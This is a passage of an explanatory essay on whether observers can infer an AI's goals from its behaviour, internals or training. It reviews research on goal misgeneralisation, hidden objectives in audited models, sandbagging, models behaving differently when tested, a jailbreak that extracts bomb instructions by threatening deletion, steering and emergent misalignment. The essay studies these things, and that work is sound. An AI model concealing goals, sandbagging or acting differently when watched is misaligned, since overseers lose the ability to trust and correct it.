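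Their main example is an AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common kinds, and nobody can tell which kind a given patient is.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | no | yes |
| 2 | low | no | yes |
| 3 | low | yes | no |
| 4 | high | yes | yes |
| 5 | low | no | no |

Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to the high value. The records don't show how either treatment works for patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 once a drug has changed their blood pressure. B cured every patient whose pressure was already high, and A cured only half of them, but those patients may differ from the others in unmeasured ways. An observer who guesses from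 their results that the AI will still prefer B may therefore be wrong.

Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that fit everything in the table. In the first, fixing the blood pressure means that A will cure only patients of kind 4 (20%), while B will cure everyone except kind 2 (80%). In the second, A will cure everyone except kind 1 (80%), while B will cure only kinds 1 and 4 (40%). An AI with either model would have behaved identically during training. With the second drug, an AI with the first model would prescribe B and an AI with the second would prescribe A, although both want their patients to recover.

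Their Theorem 1 says exactly when the observer can rule an action out. Suppose that the shift fixes some variables at the value *z*, and that the agent sees information *c* before it decides. Utility *Y* lies between 0 and 1. Write *P* and E for probabilities and averages when the agent takes action *d*, and *P′* and E′ for the same things when it takes *d′*. The observer can rule out *d′* if and only if some other action *d* satisfies

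E[*Y* | *c*, *z*] *P*(*c*, *z*) / (*P*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P*(*z*)) > (E′[*Y* | *c*, *z*] *P′*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P′*(*z*)) / (*P′*(*c*, *z*) + 1 − *P′*(*z*)).

The left side is the worst result that the agent could expect from *d* after the shift, given everything observed. The right side is the best result it could expect from *d′*. If the agent sees nothing relevant before deciding, both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

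*P*(*z*) E[*Y* | *z*] > *P′*(*z*) E′[*Y* | *z*] + 1 − *P′*(*z*).

This is easier to interpret. The observer knows how patients whose blood pressure was already high fare. For all other patients, the agent might believe that *d* will fail and *d′* will succeed.

In the example, patients of kinds 1 and 4 recover with B, so the AI must expect B to cure at least 40% of patients after the shift. It must expect A to cure patients of kind 4, and it might expect A to cure all three kinds with low pressure too, for a total of 80%. The lowest possible value of B's advantage over A is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The AI might instead expect A to cure only 20% and B to cure everyone, so the lowest possible value of A's advantage over B is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Since both values are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. But the observations do narrow the possible range of B's advantage from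 [−1, 1] to [−0.4, 0.8].

The theorem lets an observer rule out actions when the new situation was already common during training. Suppose that 90% of patients had high blood pressure, and that B cured all of them and A cured half. The AI would then expect B to cure at least 90% of patients after the shift and A to cure at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 55%, so the observer could be certain that it would prescribe B. More generally, if a share *s* of patients already had high pressure whichever treatment they received, the observer can rule out A only if B's success rate among them exceeded A's by more than (1 − *s*)/*s*. If *s* is one half or less, this threshold is at least 1, and success rates can't differ by more than 1, so the observer can never rule out either treatment.

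Because the condition is "if and only if", cleverer analysis of the same records would not help, but more varied records would. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds tighten if the agent is also grounded in environments where experimenters have already fixed some of the variables. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, no amount of past behaviour rules anything out.

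Mistaken beliefs make the agent harder to predict. If its probabilities are only within 10% of the real ones, by one standard measure of distance, the bounds in the example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. Uncertainty about the goal has a similar effect. The AI might have learned an idea of health that differs from the test result doctors record. If the observer knows that the AI's idea agrees at least 90% of the time when the test shows a healthy patient, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, both bounds are −1, and the AI's behaviour provides no information about what it will do next.

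These are limits on what an observer can prove. A doctor who thinks it unlikely that a blood pressure drug would reverse the ranking of two treatments can reasonably bet that the AI will prescribe B. The doctor could also try the AI under supervision on a few patients who take both drugs and see what it prescribes.

### Truthful until powerful

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion piece in Scientific American, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues that safety testing can provide only an illusion of success, mainly because some situations are too dangerous to try. He points out that a language model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. All the evidence before that date fits both. Researchers can simulate a situation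 in which a model has power, but they can't give it real power to see what it does. Infinitely many misaligned goals also fit any set of tests.

Arvan's date has now passed without any model taking power, but anyone can replace it with a later one. Nelson Goodman made a similar point about emeralds in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green until some future date and blue afterwards.

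Arvan is right that behaviour alone can't distinguish between his two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule,

P(honest | data) / P(switch | data) = [P(honest) / P(switch)] × [P(data | honest) / P(data | switch)].

Both hypotheses predict the data equally well, so the last ratio is 1 and the data don't change their relative probability. But one hypothesis may have been much more likely from the start, even if there are infinitely many alternatives, because their total probability can be small. If the probability of a switch is 1/200 for the first possible date, 1/400 for the next, 1/800 for the next and so on, the total is only 1/100.

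We have several reasons to think some hypotheses are more likely than others. A rule with an arbitrary date in it is more complicated than the same rule without one. A switch that never operates during training does not improve a model's score, so training does not select for it. Someone could still build one in on purpose, so it matters who trained the model and on what. Finally, models that behave identically may differ inside, and researchers can look for those differences, just as a mechanic can open a device to check for a timer instead of waiting for it to go off. Arvan replies that studies of a model's internals also cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. That is a good reason not to treat them as proof, but they may still change how likely we should think each hypothesis is.

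Arvan proposes controlling AI as we control people, with police, armies and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the hypotheses that an AI responds to deterrence and that it responds to deterrence only until next year also fit the same data. If we can trust past evidence that deterrence works, we can sometimes trust past evidence of other kinds.

His argument is much stronger without the date. An employee who is honest only because he might get caught wants money and can tell when nobody is watching. He doesn't need a special rule that tells him when to start stealing. Similarly, a model might have a goal that honesty serves for now, and be able to plan well enough to notice when that changes. This hypothesis isn't obviously more complicated than the hypothesis that the model is simply honest. Training doesn't clearly count against it either, since training rewards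 honest answers whatever the reason for them, and planning is useful for many tasks.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that different hypotheses about a model's alignment can imply identical behaviour in every situation that evaluators test and different behaviour elsewhere. Unlike most gaps in evidence, these may depend partly on the thing being studied, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. If it does, running more tests of the same kind doesn't help. Tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use would be more informative, but evaluators would also have to know that the model can't distinguish them.

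One response is to consider many possible goals instead of looking for a single answer. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's outputs to assign a probability to each of many possible reward functions. If the probabilities are widely spread, the evidence leaves the goal uncertain. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests going further and using all the reward functions compatible with the evidence to set an upper bound on the probability that a model will do something harmful in untested conditions.

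This reflects the uncertainty better than a single best guess, but it still relies on normative assumptions. *The Alignment Auditor* starts by treating every feature of an answer as equally likely to matter to the model. It also assumes that the model usually prefers answers with a higher reward, so it would infer the wrong goals for a model that systematically failed to achieve its own. Any limit on the risk of harm covers only the goals on the list, so it doesn't apply to a model whose goal is "truthful until powerful" if nobody has included that goal.

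### When the simplest goal is not the intended one

Simplicity may help observers guess what an agent has learned, but the simplest goal that fits the training isn't always the one its designers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of this. They trained small neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

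When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles on the way. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the training reward. It differs from an ordinary failure, in which the agent stops acting competently.

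The agent's behaviour in training fitted at least three goals: reaching the coin, moving right and reaching the wall. Moving the coin showed that reaching it was not the agent's main goal, and further experiments favoured moving right over reaching the wall. These tests did not require looking inside the network, but someone had to think of moving the coin.

In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key, and keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.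 It had come to treat collecting keys as something like a goal in itself.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in new levels. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered across only the rightmost fifth of each level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported a method for training an agent to pursue the coin without any information about rewards in the new levels, though the agent kept learning from those levels.

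These results are encouraging about ordinary underdetermination. They agree with Bellot and colleagues' theorem that wider experience makes an agent easier to predict. But they come from simple games in which the researchers already knew the candidate goals and could vary the feature that distinguished them. Developers of a language model don't have a short list of the goals it might have learned.

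### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a model's objective without such a list. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the study as an auditing game. One team trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The team then trained the model not to reveal that it was doing so.

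Other teams then had to find the objective. Their methods included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internals and searching its training data. Three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth was the only one without access to the training data, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of it.

This supports the reply to Arvan that training history can favour one hypothesis over another. It is less encouraging about inferring goals from behaviour, since the team without the training data did not find the objective. But one failure is weak evidence, because that team may also have been less skilful or less lucky. The training data was also unusually helpful, because the researchers had deliberately put the objective there. It would give a less obvious clue to a goal that a model had picked up by accident.

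A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Some models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

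The investigator, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. They ran 16 attempts for each model and each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it used only ordinary conversation. Some behaviours, such as flattery, were obvious from the model's normal answers. The best additional tool raised the rate to 58%. With this tool, another model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped with some models, but on average did worse than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs.

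The investigator therefore learned more from behaviour when it could make a model behave in unusual ways. For example, it rarely discovered through ordinary conversation what was wrong with the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue about the training data led the investigator to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. It found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

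Success also varied with how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models. The rate was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from sample conversations and had received the stronger training against admitting it. On that group, no tool was more than about two percentage points better than ordinary conversation. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that conceals its goals without being trained to.

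Some failures came from the investigator rather than a lack of evidence. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that contained direct descriptions of this, but misread them as descriptions of sycophancy. It also left the basic tool for continuing texts unused in two-thirds of the attempts where the tool was available. A more capable investigator would probably do better, but the models under investigation may become more capable too.

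Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier auditing game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Auditors who could see only inputs and outputs were unable to identify the sandbagging models. As with the father at the chessboard, poor performance may come from lack of skill or lack of motive.

Finding a hidden behaviour is easier than finding a goal. An investigator who discovers that a model favours Russia in policy discussions has learned how it behaves in those discussions, but not what it would do if it controlled a government's communications. In these tests, all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew there was something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

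## Whether understanding a model's internals gives control over it

Developers who can't tell a model's goals from its behaviour can look inside the model, where they can read and change every number. Many researchers hope that understanding a model's internals will let them fix it, just as a mechanic who knows why a car stalls can usually repair it.

The hope that understanding a model gives control over it would be justified if someone understood the model completely. Understanding an agent includes knowing what it would do if its workings were different, so they would know which change, if any, would produce the behaviour they wanted. But nobody understands a large language model that well. The practical question is whether researchers' partial knowledge gives them a similar degree of control.

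Understanding a model's internals might help developers control it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Testers discover that a model will explain how to make a bomb if the user threatens to delete it. The test doesn't show why the safeguard fails or which part of the model is responsible. The developers can block that wording, but users may find another. Retraining the model is expensive and may change other behaviour. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that developers who knew which components caused a fault could repair those and leave the rest alone. They add that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, so nobody can fully establish it without studying the model's internals.

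Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the more modest claim that interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is one of several "enablers" that can strengthen other safeguards, such as training and monitoring. This implies that better understanding makes control easier, but not that it is enough for control.

### How researchers read and change a model

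A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each layer adds to these numbers and passes the list on. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect something from the activations. For example, they might record a model's activations while it reads a thousand toxic comments and a thousand harmless ones, then find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

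*w* · *h* + *b*

is usually positive when the activations *h* come from a toxic comment and negative when they don't. The probe doesn't change the model.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that breaks activations down into parts that people may be able to interpret. It works in two steps:

*a* = σ(*Wh* + *b*),  *ĥ* = *Da* + *c*.

The first step turns the activations *h* into a longer list *a*, and σ sets most of its entries to zero. The second step approximately rebuilds *h* from the remaining nonzero entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of *a* is called a feature, and the matching column of *D* is the direction that the feature adds to the activations. Researchers often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to mentions of chemistry and another to mentions of furniture.

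A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital. When the patient says that it was probably just stress, the chatbot agrees. To make it less sycophantic, researchers can write pairs of sentences, one that keeps to an honest assessment and one that gives in, and record the activations for each. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

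*v* = mean(*h* | keeps to its assessment) − mean(*h* | gives in).

While the chatbot writes its answers, they replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push.

Probes measure properties of a model's internal state, while steering vectors are used to change its behaviour. A probe may detect toxicity from numbers that have little effect on what the model writes next, so changing those numbers may do little to make the text less toxic. Control engineers distinguish observability from controllability for the same reason, since being able to measure a property doesn't guarantee that a given input can change it.

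### Where a fact is and where to change it

Researchers used to assume that to correct a model's factual beliefs, they should first find where it stores a fact and then edit that place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and 652 facts it already completed correctly.

They located each fact with a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model in their example gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then copy some of the original activations back into the disrupted run, a few layers at a time, and see how far the probability recovers. The measure is

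(restored − disrupted) / (original − disrupted).

If restoring certain layers brings the probability back up to 0.462, their tracing effect is 0.461/0.922, or one half. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the information.

Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer. They measured success as the share of the maximum possible increase in the false answer's probability. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, success averaged 99%. But edits there were no more successful for facts that tracing had located in that layer. The correlation between the tracing result and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

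The edits had an average success rate above 96% at every layer tried except the last. Researchers could therefore change a fact without editing the place where it seemed to be stored. This is less strange if information passes through many layers on its way to the output, because an edit at any of those layers could then change the output, wherever the fact is stored.

Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that resembled causal tracing more closely. In one, they gave the model a disrupted prompt and edited the model to produce the correct answer. Tracing results were then somewhat related to editing success, but researchers would still have done better to ignore them and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

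Knowledge of a model's internals has still helped with editing, though understanding how information is represented has helped more than knowing where it seems to be. ROME relied on a theory of how certain layers store associations, and it worked even though tracing was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. According to Barez and colleagues, early editing methods substantially damaged models' other abilities, and newer methods have greatly reduced that damage by using discoveries about how activations represent knowledge.

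### The predict/control discrepancy

By 2024, several groups had found that the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour differed from the best one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) named this the "predict/control discrepancy" in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. They noted that it isn't necessarily surprising, because a probe can pick up correlations that play no part in producing the output. They also suggested a reason it might be especially common in language models.

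Imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to the representation of each token:

*t*′(*i*) = *t*(*i*) + *At*(*i*−1).

Here *t*(*i*) represents the present token, *t*(*i*−1) represents the previous one, and *A* is a fixed matrix that rotates the previous token's information into a different direction so the two don't get mixed up. If a direction *v* originally meant "toxic", *v* now means that the present token is toxic, and *Av* means that the previous one was.

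Suppose researchers train a probe on the last word of each prompt, which is usually a harmless word such as "the". Because that word isn't toxic, the probe learns to detect *Av*, and it may be very accurate. But if later layers compute the toxicity of the next word by giving the present word (*v*) a weight of 0.9 and the previous word (*Av*) a weight of 0.1, a push of one unit along *Av* changes the total by only 0.1, while the same push along *v* changes it by 0.9. The best direction for steering would combine the two in proportions that can't be determined from the probe.

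Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative and didn't test it on a real model. But it shows that a discrepancy can exist even when the probe has found a genuine representation of toxicity rather than a coincidence in the data.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar division among the features of sparse autoencoders. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google. They identified the words each feature stood for by applying the model's final, word-choosing step directly to the feature, a technique called the logit lens. They then gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how often the words that activate the feature are the words it stands for. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce those words when researchers amplify the feature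 after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it, they saw no useful effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. A feature in layer 22 stood for "hair", though other words activated it. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

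This suggested that earlier attempts to steer with sparse autoencoders had done badly partly because researchers chose features by what activated them. Arad and colleagues tested the idea on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, using the larger Gemma model. Excluding features with low output scores raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered results with the benchmark's published results for sparse autoencoders, which were lower than their own unfiltered results. The filter also only identifies features that already work for steering.

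To calculate a feature's output score, researchers have to amplify the feature and see what happens. They find out which features give control by trying to control the model with them, because observing the model's internal state isn't enough to show this.

### Detecting errors without being able to correct them

The discrepancy matters more when a model makes serious mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could use a model's internals to correct its errors in medical triage. They gave models 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model they studied in most detail, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) in its written answers.

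A probe trained on the model's activations did much better. Given a random hazardous case and a random harmless one, the probe scores the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain far more information than its behavior reflects, and they tried several ways to make the model use this information.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
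|---|---|---|
| Amplifying features of a sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Changing activations at the layer where hits and misses differed most | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, standard strength | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, ten times the strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest steering raised the total from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards. At standard strength, the vector did no better than a push in a random direction, which corrected seven errors and caused seven. At five times the standard strength, it clearly beat a random push. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before making this comparison at the highest strength.

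The same study also tested Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through more than 33,000 labelled medical concepts that users can adjust. The best fixed adjustment of hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Adjusting random concepts had about the same effect, so the labels gave no useful guidance for controlling the model.

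The gap between detection and control is probably smaller than these results suggest, mainly because Basu and colleagues scored the answers by searching for keywords, which missed answers that recommended urgent care in other words. With a better scoring method, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so the model may have recognised about half of the 79 hazards it was scored as missing. Basu and colleagues say that the keyword scoring doesn't bias their estimates of what steering achieved, because they scored every answer the same way. But some of the apparent corrections might have been only changes of wording.

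The probe's score is also less impressive than it looks. A single doctor wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. Of the doctor's 200 cases, 132 were hazardous, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe that could only tell the two kinds of text apart would therefore rank a hazardous case above a non-hazardous one about 83% of the time. The actual probe clearly did better, but some of its success may have come from recognising a style of writing rather than from medical knowledge.

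The sparse autoencoder's complete failure also has a likely explanation. Basu and colleagues trained it on only about 63,000 tokens, using the model's middle layer. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and amplified the top 20. They selected features that tended to be active in hazardous cases, which Arad and colleagues had shown is a poor way to choose features for steering. In the Gemma models, features from the middle layers also tended to have low output scores.

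Still, even with an accurate probe to guide them, the researchers' best method left most of the recorded errors in place. They suggest that a hospital could instead run the probe alongside the model and ask a nurse to review every case it flags. The model would go on making the same mistakes, but fewer of them would reach patients. This would give people more control over the outcome, though not over the model. Google DeepMind has this kind of help in mind when it describes interpretability as strengthening monitoring. It works only if someone has time to intervene before the harm is done.

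### Forecasting where steering will work

A steering vector can work in one layer and fail in another. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test to predict this without any training or steering. The test applies the logit lens to each layer to see what the model would answer if it stopped there, then counts how often that answer is right.

The explanation is fairly simple. Let *C* be the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for possible words. If *C* is roughly linear, adding a steering vector *d* to the activations *h* gives

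*C*(*h* + *d*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*d*).

The vector therefore helps only if *C*(*d*) gives the intended word a high score. If the logit lens already shows the right answer at some layer, the model represents that answer in a form its final step can use, and steering the model at that layer is likely to have the intended effect.

Billa tested this on 24 pairs of categories, using one-word answers and models that mostly had between about one and eight billion weights. In each of five models, steering generally had the largest effect on the pairs with the highest logit-lens accuracy. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. For instance, steering had a large effect on which continent a model named but almost none on whether it called a number odd or even.

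Ordinary probes were much less useful for this purpose. On Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe could classify the answer with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect. Billa also tried to make the model write "Paris" where it would normally write "London". Steering at layer 22 made it complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same kind of steering had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the model, where researchers conventionally steer.

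This is some of the best evidence that the right kind of understanding does give control. Researchers can forecast the effect of a change before they make it if they know that information is in a form the output can use, not just that it is present. The method also worked across models, so researchers could use a small model to guess which concepts they could steer in a larger one.

The correlations overstate how precise the forecasts are, because they include many concepts that had a logit-lens accuracy near zero and that steering did not affect. Among concepts with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it remained at 0.84 or more in three others. The method also sometimes selected the wrong layer. In a test on geography questions, steering at the selected layer had only 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best one.

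A more basic limitation is that these pushes come late in the computation and target a single word. A push that makes a model output that Big Ben is in Paris may not change how the model would plan a holiday. Billa suggests ways to extend the test to longer answers but has not yet tried them systematically.

### Control without understanding

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without knowing what they have changed. Coffee makes a sleepy driver more alert, but that doesn't mean alert people have caffeine in their brains. Similarly, a vector that makes a model more honest isn't necessarily the model's own representation of honesty.

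Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out what each kind of evidence can support, using a hierarchy of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They illustrate it with a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- **Association:** do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses? A probe can answer this.
- **Intervention:** does changing those activations change how often it refuses? Steering can answer this for the prompts that researchers try.
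- **Counterfactual:** on the particular occasion when a user got round the model's safeguards, would changing the activations have made it refuse? This requires further assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

A successful steering experiment shows that the vector is what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". It doesn't show that the vector stands for a single concept, that it is the only such vector, or that the model normally uses it to decide whether to refuse, since steering may work through a route that the model rarely uses without steering.

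The same problem affects attempts to name a sparse autoencoder's features, because evidence from inside the model also underdetermines what those features are. If an autoencoder only had to rebuild activations, it could do so equally well with its features mixed together, as long as the decoder reversed the mixing. One version might have separate features for speech and music, while another had two blends of them. Preferring sparse features narrows the choice but doesn't guarantee that only one good answer remains.

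Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take roughly half of those claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That share depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so it doesn't measure how many findings are wrong.

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers need to know why a method works to know when it will stop working. This applies even to someone who only wants to make a chatbot more polite and does not care whether a vector really represents politeness. In support of this, Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often become less effective on tasks related to, but different from, the original examples. Steering is therefore less dependable after a distribution shift, when past behaviour is also a poor guide.

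Some kinds of control don't require understanding a model's internals. To write a good prompt, a user needs to know how the model responds to instructions but doesn't need to know anything about its activations. On AxBench, prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers, roughly twice the best result that Arad and colleagues got with sparse autoencoders. Ordinary training methods also beat the autoencoders at both layers.

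Unlike steering, instructions work only if the model follows them. Barez and colleagues note that models may follow instructions less reliably in long conversations and that attackers can bypass those instructions. Steering acts directly on a model's activations, which makes it more attractive when the worry is that an agent won't accept correction, even if it is less effective on average. But it helps only if researchers can find a steering direction that works.

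### Whether better research would close the gap

Basu and colleagues suggest that the gap between what a model represents and what it does may be a "fundamental" property of language models. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since they tested two fairly small models on one task and intervened only while the models were running. They also list several approaches that might do better, including steering many layers at once, using autoencoders trained on more data, and changing the model's weights.

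Orgad and colleagues argue instead that interpretability research mainly lacks a standard of success, not methods. In other areas of machine learning, a new method has to beat existing ones on a shared test, but interpretability researchers can publish an explanation of a model without showing that anyone can use it. Many test their methods only on small models or artificial tasks and don't compare them with simple alternatives such as prompting. Orgad and colleagues propose judging this work partly by whether it leads to specific actions and whether someone has shown that those actions help.

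Orgad and colleagues give examples of work that meets this standard, though they acknowledge that such successes are a small fraction of the research. One group identified which training demonstrations were making a robot perform worse, and got the best results so far with only a third of the original data. Another extracted concepts from a chess program and taught them to strong human players.

Barez and colleagues describe a method closer to direct control, called PISCES, which uses knowledge of a model's internals to determine what to change. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features connected with an unwanted subject, such as biological toxins. It then finds the weights that produce those features and edits them to push the features in the opposite direction. They report that this reduced accuracy on the unwanted subject almost to the level of guessing, while the model kept its general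 abilities.

Poor evaluation may explain why some methods' weaknesses went unnoticed, but better evaluation can't make those methods work. Basu and colleagues did roughly what Orgad and colleagues ask for. They chose a practical task, compared several methods and measured both harm and benefit, and the methods mostly failed. There is better support for the claim that the methods are immature. Arad and colleagues improved steering by selecting different features from the same kind of autoencoder, and newer editing methods cause less damage than ROME did. So it is unreasonable to treat the present gap as permanent, but nobody has shown how much of it will close.

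### Facts, concepts and goals

Most of these experiments are about facts, concepts or mistakes on a task, not an agent's goals. Hase and colleagues changed a model's answer about where a landmark was, and Billa changed which word came next. The triage model may have missed hazards because it used its information badly, and nothing suggests that it had a goal of harming patients.

Their results therefore don't show how hard it would be to change a goal. This might be harder than changing a fact about the Space Needle, because the fact has a single correct answer that researchers can look for, while a goal affects many actions in situations nobody has listed. It might also be easier in some respects. If one internal state guides many of an agent's decisions, researchers have many chances to detect it, and changing it could have a large effect.

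A few findings involve something closer to a goal than a single fact. Researchers have found a direction in several models that strongly affects their general tendency to refuse requests. Billa mentions work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found directions for 171 emotion concepts and showed that they influenced its behaviour, so steering isn't limited to small models. When Sen Sharma and colleagues transplanted a coding model's task signal, it carried an aim from one program to another, though the aim came from the prompt and lasted only for a short task.

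All of these researchers knew what they were looking for. To calculate a steering vector for refusal, they needed examples of the model refusing and complying. Developers who suspect that a model has an unknown goal can't collect examples of it in the same way. In AuditBench, where the investigator had to discover what was wrong with each model, tools that used the model's internals did worse on average than the best tools that didn't.

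Even if developers found a direction connected with an unwanted goal and pushed against it, they would have to check whether the goal was gone. They can test whether a fact was removed by rephrasing the question, but with a goal they would see only that the model behaved well in the situations they tried. The model would behave well there if the goal were gone, but also if the push had only stopped it from acting on the goal in those situations. Barez and colleagues note that conventional methods for removing knowledge often suppress it without eliminating it, so it can return later.

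## Whether developers who shape an agent's goals can predict them

Developers usually shape a model's goals by choosing its training examples and how its answers are scored, and rarely try to edit its internals. This gives them a great deal of control, since they can turn the same starting network into a polite assistant, a coding agent or a flatterer. If shaping a goal also let developers predict it, they would know an agent's goals from how they trained it.

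Developers who shape an agent's goals may not be able to predict them. An owner who scolds a dog for taking food from the table may teach it to leave the food alone, or to wait until nobody is in the room. The owner chose the training but still has to find out which lesson the dog learned. Similarly, a small network trained to play CoinRun ran past the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. Training a language model on one narrow habit can also change behaviour that the training examples didn't cover.

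### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with security flaws that the user hadn't requested and wasn't warned about. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. But in conversations unrelated to programming, they also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba.

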